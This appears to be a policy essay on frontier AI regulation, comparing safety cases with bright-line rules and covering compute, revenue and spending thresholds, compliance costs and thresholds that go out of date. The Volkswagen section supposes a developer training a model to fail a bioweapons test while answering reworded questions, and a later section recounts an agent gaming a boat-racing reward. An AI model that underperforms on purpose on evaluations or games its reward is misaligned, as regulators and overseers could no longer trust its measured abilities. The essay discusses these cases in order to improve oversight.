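Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In aviation, engineers work to reduce danger throughout design and construction, and testing is only part of the evidence. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and didn't find a problem. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision the company has already made.

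A safety case also depends heavily on what its author counts as a danger. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could cause that much harm, and who should decide. If the developer decides, it could exclude an awkward fault from its safety case without saying anything false.

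The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's more basic worry is that writing safety cases is bad for researchers' thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development. They argue for better safety cases rather than bright lines, and they object to a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into hard standards because that would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful.

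Feakins and colleagues reviewed published papers and proposals, but they didn't test whether regulators can spot a bad AI safety case or whether developers that write good ones have fewer accidents. Their criticisms may matter less as researchers improve the method. But a government that required safety cases now would probably receive documents with many of the weaknesses the review describes.

### Passing the test

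Volkswagen showed that a company can also defeat a precise rule. American law limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit, and regulators checked this with a standard laboratory test. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test from clues such as steering wheel position. The software fully activated the emission controls during the test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal driving. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

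Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen talked its way past a bright line by telling regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were to blame. It admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

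The bright-line rule then became useful again, because American law specifically banned "defeat devices" and prosecutors didn't have to argue about whether a reasonable carmaker would emit 40 times the limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

An AI developer could do something similar with a published test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons, by training the model to fail the test's questions but answer them when they are reworded. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping some questions secret and testing the model again after release, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. A simple security requirement, such as encrypting stored weights, is harder to cheat on this way, although a company could still fake its records or encrypt only the copy that the inspector sees.

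### Writing the rule

Companies can also influence a rule before it becomes law. In *Deep Water*, the presidential commission found that the American offshore regulator relied on technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the oil industry. The commission thought these standards increasingly fell short of the industry's best practice. An honest inspector who applied a weak standard correctly would still have reached the wrong result.

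AI companies have similar opportunities. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, and CSIS concluded that the state laws that passed mirrored what the industry was already doing. A developer has a strong reason to suggest a rule it already meets, but this overlap doesn't prove regulatory capture, because some existing practices are probably good and the companies know a lot about them.

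A company normally has to lobby more publicly to shape a rule in its favour than to get a weak safety case approved. It may need to persuade only a few officials in private to accept a safety case, but it has to persuade them again for each new model. Once it gets a favourable number into law, that number may protect it for years, and an official who can see that the number is too weak can't simply ask for more.

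### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on roadmaps for future safety work and on risk reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. Anthropic therefore moved from something like a fixed commitment towards something more like a safety case.

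Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said tests didn't always clearly show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures alone.

Transformer, an AI news publication, titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* magazine he worried that losing a clear tripwire could let danger increase gradually, without ever causing enough alarm at any one moment to make the company stop. A harsher interpretation is that Anthropic kept the promise only until keeping it was likely to require a sacrifice.

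The old pledge was never a full bright line, because Anthropic decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. It was also free to rewrite the policy. A statute would have taken away that freedom. It would also have answered part of the company's main argument by binding its American competitors, though not developers in China.

Existing laws wouldn't have preserved the pledge. California's law, which was already in force, lets a large developer change its safety framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would allow the same. To hold Anthropic to a pause, a legislature would have had to write that duty into law, along with a test for when it applied. If the test had been only "adequate safeguards," the company and the regulator would have argued over whether the safeguards were adequate, which Anthropic previously decided alone.

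Even then, companies could have pressed the legislature to relax the requirement. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut several pollutants from new cars by about 90% by the mid-1970s. The carmakers said they couldn't do it in time. The Environmental Protection Agency postponed some of the limits in 1973, and Congress later allowed further delays and permanently weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides. But the companies had to win those concessions in public, and most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

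## Do clear thresholds help small developers?

A clear threshold could help a small developer in two ways. The developer might find out cheaply that a law doesn't apply to it. If the law does apply, a specific duty might let the developer comply without hiring lawyers and safety specialists to work out what the duty means. There is much better evidence for the first benefit than for the second.

### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

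Suppose a ten-person start-up with $2 million in yearly revenue wants to sell an AI assistant to vets. It downloads an open model, whose weights anyone may use, with 70 billion parameters. The original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). The start-up plans to fine-tune the model (train it further) on 1 billion tokens of veterinary records. Before renting computers, the founders want to know whether a frontier AI law covers them.

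Under a FLOP line they can use a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the original model and 4.2 × 10^20 for the fine-tuning. The founders needed only simple arithmetic to find that the total is below both the EU's threshold and California's.

The law must specify whose computation counts. If it added the compute used for the original training to the compute used for fine-tuning, anyone who fine-tuned an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed a 10^26 threshold as soon as training began. The final version of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, fine-tuning a covered model counted only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is about 70,000 times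 what the start-up plans to use.

A revenue threshold is even easier to check, because a start-up's founders can look at last year's accounts. They would need to check further only if a larger company owned the start-up and the law counted the whole group's revenue.

A "serious risk" test is much harder. President Biden's executive order defined its most advanced models partly by "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", and included models that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A veterinary assistant will know about anthrax. The founders would have to decide whether it could help someone make a weapon, and how much help is serious. They couldn't rely on safeguards, because the definition covered models regardless of them. They also couldn't test the assistant until they had built it. (Even Biden's order relied on its compute line for reporting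 until the Commerce Department could write its own technical conditions.)

| Test | What the start-up must find out | Can it know before starting? |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP line | Size of the model and of the training data; the original developer's compute, if that counts | Usually |
| Revenue line | Last year's revenue, including any parent company's if that counts | Yes |
| "Serious risk" | What the finished model can do, how easily others could make it dangerous, and how much danger is serious | Mostly not |

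The start-up can easily tell that it falls below the FLOP threshold, partly because it is so far below it. A developer close to the threshold would have more trouble. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count the computing it used to generate artificial training data, to repeat part of a run that crashed, or to try a technique that didn't work. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but their answers may vary from state to state. Small firms can mostly ignore them, since no plausible way of counting would multiply the start-up's total by 70,000.

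### When a modified model counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. In guidelines published shortly before the duties took effect, the European Commission (2025) took the view that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

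A third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5,000 times what the start-up plans to use. The start-up can compare its 1 billion tokens with a third of the original developer's 15 trillion instead of using the formula, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations.

If the start-up doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The start-up would still be about 80 times below the lower threshold, but a more ambitious modifier could cross it only because the original developer had kept its figures secret.

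Small developers could fairly often be unsure whether a model crosses a compute threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson said companies should find it easy to tell whether their models exceed 10^23 FLOP. But it also reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, had found at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that might be. A company can count its own compute, but a start-up working with someone else's model may have to guess.

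A modifier's duties after crossing the line also depend on the original model. If that model does not have systemic risk, the modifier only has to document its changes and training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the model does have systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk, and must notify the Commission.

The one-third threshold doesn't guarantee how the start-up will be classified. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning won't make a company a provider, but that the guidelines aren't binding and each case needs individual assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge, also treats "significant change" as a case-by-case question. Still, the Commission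 says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so the start-up has good reason to rely on them.

A more serious objection is that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a company that trains a model on hate speech. The company might use a tiny fraction of the original compute and have no duty under the Act to assess the result. Researchers have also found that minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

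Regulators could instead treat every modification as significant until tests show otherwise. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to measure such changes by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. But a start-up would then have to build its model and run the comparison before it knew its legal position. Hacker and Holweg think this would be too heavy a burden for many companies that build on other people's models.

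They would keep the one-third line and add a short risk review. A company below the line would still become a provider if the review found major risks. This would catch the hate-speech model and probably spare the vets' assistant, but someone at the start-up would have to do the review and judge which risks were major. The public would be safer, but the start-up would lose some of the certainty it got from the compute line.

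A developer exempt from one law is still subject to others. Hacker and Holweg point out that a company the AI Act doesn't treat as a provider may still have to pay compensation if a model it modified hurts someone.

### What compliance costs small companies

Good cost estimates for frontier AI duties are hard to find. The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a better source. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine that assessment. These requirements are a reasonable comparison for the audits in Illinois's AI law and the FRONTIER Act.

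Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied the costs in 2006. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion, as Fox News reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* includes the GAO figures for the sizes in between:

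| Market value | Audit fees per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | $1.14 |
| $75–250 million | $0.56 |
| $250–500 million | $0.40 |
| $500–700 million | $0.30 |
| $700 million–1 billion | $0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | $0.13 |

At these rates, a small company with $20 million in revenue would pay $228,000 and a large one with $2 billion would pay $2.6 million. Costs do fall as companies get smaller, but much more slowly than revenue does. (These are total audit fees, so Sarbanes-Oxley is responsible for only part of them.)

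GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes the same pattern in later research. Some compliance costs are fixed, so they burden small companies more. Large companies can also afford better control systems, so their auditors have less to test.

This counts against detailed mandates, but Section 404 isn't a bright-line rule. It requires "adequate" controls, and some of the cost came from working out what that meant. beSpacific's *GAO Reports on Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance Costs for Small Companies* quotes a passage saying that small companies told GAO they were unsure how the existing guidance applied to them. The law firm Cooley notes in *GAO Releases Report on SOX 404* that much of the expense seemed to come from one-time start-up costs and confusion over how to begin. Clearer instructions could have reduced the confusion.

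By 2013 the cost of the outside auditor's check had fallen for companies of every size. Regulators may have helped by rewriting the auditing standard in 2007 to remove procedures they considered unnecessary, but companies and auditors had also had time to practise. The cost was still significant for small companies. A company still has to pay for the work a rule requires, even if clear wording can save it from paying for advice.

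A bright-line rule can also require work that a small company doesn't need. A rule that two people must approve each request to copy model weights is easy to understand, but it is harder for a small company to follow. A laboratory with 3,000 employees can easily find two people to cover nights and holidays, while the ten-person start-up would have to keep a fifth of its staff on call. Under a duty of reasonable care, the start-up could probably comply by doing less. Specific duties therefore save a small company money only if they reduce its legal bills by more than the unnecessary safeguards cost.

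Few small companies are affected by these thresholds yet. The American state laws apply their fullest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to *Legal Considerations*, training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP cost over $100 million in 2024, so a developer with no revenue would have needed rich investors to reach that threshold. A small company is more likely to be covered in the EU, because the compute threshold there is ten times lower and has no minimum revenue.

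### The cliff

A company that grows past a threshold can acquire a whole set of duties at once, though evidence from auditing suggests that the added cost is real but modest. In a sample of 96 public companies between 2019 and 2023, GAO (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from the outside auditor's check. Fees generally levelled off the following year. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies, and the figure leaves out extra work by the companies' own staff.

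How much crossing a threshold hurts a company depends on what the threshold measures. If full compliance with an AI law costs $3 million a year, a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales and $3 million in costs. It might delay a contract until January or restructure to stay below the line, but a cost of 0.6% of revenue won't stop it from growing. The same cost could ruin a start-up that crossed a compute threshold with $4 million in revenue. Lawmakers who want to protect small companies should therefore include revenue or spending in the threshold.

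The EU's threshold imposes duties particularly suddenly. A developer has to estimate its compute before a large training run, and if it contests its classification, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A small company with an inefficient but harmless model could therefore spend money on compliance before winning its exemption.

Lawmakers can replace one large jump in obligations with several smaller ones, as the FRONTIER Act does with its two tiers. They can also give companies more time to comply. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a newly listed company with less than $1.235 billion in yearly revenue can go without the outside auditor's check for up to five years. Both approaches still use bright lines that a company can plan for. A principle such as reasonable care avoids sudden jumps because what is reasonable can grow with the company, but the company can't look up how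 much more it has to do each year.

Exemptions can also leave problems in place. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 others. This sample wasn't representative either, and the exempt companies may have had weaker controls simply because they were smaller. Even so, exempting small AI developers from audits to save them money could leave problems undetected that an audit would have found.

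### Covering companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would no longer base a law's coverage of companies on the models they develop. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office; Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.) Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

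A spending threshold would be very easy for the veterinary start-up to apply. The sample wording includes a long definition of advanced AI research, with vague phrases such as "foreseeable aim", but a company whose total spending is $3 million doesn't need to read it. Only companies with budgets near $1 billion would need lawyers to argue about the definition, and they can afford them. The regulator could also focus its limited time on the five to ten American companies at the frontier.

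Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that many dangers come from the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm that isn't part of any finished model. Two models that are each fairly safe might be dangerous together. They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, while one failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

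Covering companies rather than individual models would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a duty to report on each new one needs a definition of "new". The Commission had the same problem with modified models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous behaviour it had found, and report separately on especially risky decisions.

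Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, agrees that compute is a poor way to define the frontier but wants a different replacement. She sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds. Biden's order set the 10^26 figure before any model had reached it. She cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030, and calls the cost to developers of harmless models a "compliance tax". A developer can also stay below the threshold by distilling a powerful model into a small one, so two models with the same abilities may face different rules.

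Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would probably match the risk better than compute does. But it would recreate many of the problems that the "serious risk" test poses for small developers, who would have to test their models after building them and keep checking whether the definition had changed. Her compliance tax is also a stronger objection to the EU's law than to the American state laws, because the state laws have a revenue threshold.

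One clear advantage of a capability test over a spending line is that it can catch a dangerous model from a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may fail if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. Lowering the spending line far enough to cover every company with such a model would bring in many of the small developers the line was supposed to spare.

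## How quickly do fixed requirements go out of date?

A compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow as it gets older. Developers use more compute every year, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional models begins to cover ordinary ones. They also find ways to get the same capability from less compute, so models as dangerous as the ones the drafters had in mind can stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of these dangerous models, and lowering it would cover more ordinary ones.

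### More models cross the line

Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). If a legislature sets a threshold at the size of today's largest training run and the trend continues, the largest run in two years will use 25 times that much compute. Compute is also getting cheaper. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost over $100 million in 2024. If its whole cost fell as fast as the price of chip performance, the same run would cost about $20 million in 2028.

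The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023 and is already out of date. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March of that year, was the first model above it. During 2024, developers announced roughly two more each month, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI's latest count has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that may be. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total is almost certainly higher now.

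Far fewer models are known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. The same list has two, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26.

These are outsiders' estimates, because many developers don't publish their compute. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 figures as high-precision. Where it lacked details, it often estimated compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A developer can count its own compute much more accurately, but a regulator looking for developers that had failed to notify it would face the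 same difficulty as Epoch.

Forecasts suggest that both compute thresholds will cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

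The forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch knows of no larger run since. Developers may have larger runs they haven't disclosed, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have also put a lot of their compute into experiments on more efficient training methods. If their progress comes more from better methods than from bigger runs, California's threshold will cover fewer models than the forecasters expected and miss more of the capable ones.

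Covering too many models is the less serious problem. Each extra model means more checks, which strengthens the cost argument for specific rules over principles. The revenue threshold in the American state laws also spares smaller companies, however many models pass 10^26 FLOP, although the EU has no such threshold.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold for "systemic" AI models, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Yet *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of additional models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

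### The same capability from less compute

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will then take

10^26 ÷ g^t

after t years. The last column of the table shows how long it takes for that capability to fall below even the EU's line:

| g | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
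|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The open model in the veterinary example took only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At g = 3, a developer two and a half years from now could do with that much compute what takes 10^26 FLOP today. At g = 6, this would be possible in about 18 months.

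Cheaper chips add to the effect. If g is 3 and chips also improve by 49% a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $5 million in two years. At g = 6 it will cost about $1.25 million. A start-up with no revenue could raise that much, and it would fall below both lines in a law that set one for compute and one for revenue.

xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. By December 2026, 22 months later, a developer could match it from below California's line if g is more than about 2.3.

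### How fast is g?

The value of g is very uncertain, but almost every estimate is well above 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about 3 and 4, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found about 6, with a range from 2 to 50 across families of models. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a weighted average of its results, although their median is 16.

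Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that g is about 10 when training after the main run is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He adds that his answer could change from day to day.

The estimates vary so much mainly because good data are scarce. Researchers need to know how much compute a model used, how capable it is and when it came out. Developers often keep the first secret, and the tests used to measure the second wear out quickly. One comparison gives an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would make g about 240 million. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI was already ahead of xAI in its methods, so no single g describes every company at once. (If Epoch's figure for Grok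 4 is right, GPT-5 used about 10^26 FLOP and sits almost exactly on California's line.)

Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from, which affects who can use them. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the same holds for other improvements, much of the measured progress comes from running a few good ideas at larger scale, and a developer working far below the threshold would gain less than the average figure suggests. But their experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. They also didn't measure gains from better training data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

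Even under the pessimistic estimates, a threshold would go out of date within a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds as methods improve. If a single consumer graphics card eventually became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, no threshold would help, because officials couldn't monitor every computer with such a card.

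### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can cut the required compute in one step. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. A similar saving would reduce a 10^26 FLOP training run to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, though this is only a rough guide because today's models are vastly larger than DistilBERT. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a distilled model can have abilities that were first produced in another model's training run. A law that counts only the small model's own training will therefore undercount the compute behind its abilities.

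However, someone has to train the large model first. Distillation lets other developers catch up, but not reach a new level of capability before anyone else. If the first developer is above the line, officials can learn about the capability from that developer and expect copies to follow.

Developers can also get more out of a model after training by using more compute each time it answers, known as inference compute. They might let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. It found that every compute threshold it examined counts training compute but not inference compute.

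*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring both, with a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training and inference compute were weighted equally, a hundredfold increase in inference would make up for a hundredfold cut in training. But the weights probably differ between tasks, and a combined measure would be hard to use in law because a developer knows its training compute before it releases a model, while its customers decide afterwards how much inference to buy. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks adding inference to the threshold would cause serious problems, although he argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference could break training thresholds altogether.

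He may be right about the threshold, but relying on inference makes a dangerous capability more expensive to use. Once a developer has trained the capability into a model, anyone with a copy can use it fairly cheaply. If it instead depends on thousands of attempts at each problem, every user has to pay for those attempts every time. The expense might stop a lone criminal but would do little to stop a government.

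### Named tests wear out too

Maldonado would replace compute with a definition based on what models can do. To make that a bright line, the law would have to specify a test and a score. AI researchers already use many such tests, called benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues note that most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

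Ho and colleagues' statistical model shows why this happens so fast. It puts models and benchmarks on the same scale and predicts a score with

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Far below that point models score close to zero, and far above it they all get nearly everything right. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 5 (an invented figure). The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year when Ho and colleagues wrote. A year before they reached the benchmark's level of difficulty they would score 6%, and a year after it they would score 94%. The benchmark would have been informative for about two years.

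Some don't last even that long. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, in July 2025, when the best model could solve about 5% of them. About fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch had published the corrected version in June 2026 to deal with errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

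OpenAI has withdrawn its support for two versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. In February 2026 it audited one of them, SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. If a law had used a SWE-bench score to decide which models it covered, the score would have understated some models' abilities because of the faulty checks and overstated the abilities of models that had memorised answers.

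Saturation matters less if a test measures a danger that doesn't depend on what other models can do. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if every rival can do the same. A legislature could keep such a test in place for years after every new model started to fail it, though it might then be banning the whole industry's products. But leaked questions and errors in the answer key would ruin this kind of test too.

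Test designers also have fewer easy options left. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Greg Burnham argued that a new reasoning benchmark has to give up at least one of four features: it uses only text, its tasks are short, it is easy to grade, and human experts do better on it than AI. An inspector can do without the first two, but a bright-line rule needs a test that is easy to grade, so drafters would probably have to accept longer and more expensive tests.

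### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI use the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrow the idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would have to race well to get them. Instead, the agent drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats. In law, a proxy can also serve its purpose well at first and stop doing so when the technology changes.

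American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and foreign companies sold them freely, so the controls mostly hurt American exporters. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, to 85,000 million. On average, the limit nearly doubled every year between 1991 and 2000.

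Raising the limit could no longer fix the rule once engineers learned, in the late 1990s, to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A buyer could get around any limit by buying more machines that each fell below it. The government still kept the measure until 2006, and Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which it bore no significant relation to the purpose of the controls.

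Frontier AI laws face both of these problems. As training runs grow, officials can raise the compute threshold, as the Clinton administration did for computer exports. Inference compute poses the same problem as clusters, because it gives developers another way to reach the same capability and a training threshold doesn't measure it.

California's legislators tried to address both ways a fixed threshold goes out of date when they wrote SB 1047, but in different drafts. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the May 2024 version also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught efficient models below the compute threshold, but it would have invited disputes about what was reasonable to expect. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature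 dropped that clause and added a requirement that a model have cost more than $100 million. With chips improving by 49% a year, $100 million buys more than twice as much compute after two years. The cost requirement would therefore have kept raising the effective compute threshold, even as better methods reduced the compute a developer needed.

### What an ageing threshold can still do

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and reply that a threshold only has to be a first filter, as Schuett and colleagues proposed. *Beyond Training* agrees that thresholds are still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but argues that they can't govern what happens after training.

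This is a better answer to the complaint that the filter catches too many models than to the complaint that it misses some. If the filter catches a harmless model, a later assessment can release the developer from further duties, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no later assessment. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, whereas under California's law a model must exceed 10^26 FLOP to count as a frontier model.

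However, even a threshold that misses the imitators can give officials some warning of them. Suppose the first developer to reach a dangerous capability uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and reports what it finds. Other developers can then match it from below 10^26 after about 18 months if g is 3, or 8 months if g is 10. If the first developer used 5 × 10^27 FLOP instead, the warning would last about three and a half years at g = 3 and 20 months at g = 10. So if the largest runs keep growing, leaving the line where it is would make the warning longer. (Distillation could shorten it a great deal, and the first developer would have to recognise the capability and report it.)

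Winter and Bullock accept that a rule that fits its purpose badly can still be better than the alternative, because a simple rule is easier to follow and enforce. An outdated compute threshold is easier to defend if developers who cross it must file a report than if they must abandon the model.

Some outdated rules aren't worth having. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress set detailed requirements for digital audio recorders because it expected digital tape to become a standard household product. The Act excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an MP3 player from 1998, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't apply, because the Rio copied its music from a computer. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Congress had relied on a prediction about a single product, and the prediction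 was wrong. A compute threshold is safer, because developers still need a lot of compute to push the frontier forward, whichever methods they use.

### Principles age as well

Someone has to keep deciding what a principle means, even if its wording lasts. Opponents of bright lines often overlook this and assume that a principle stays current by itself because its words are general enough to cover new technology.

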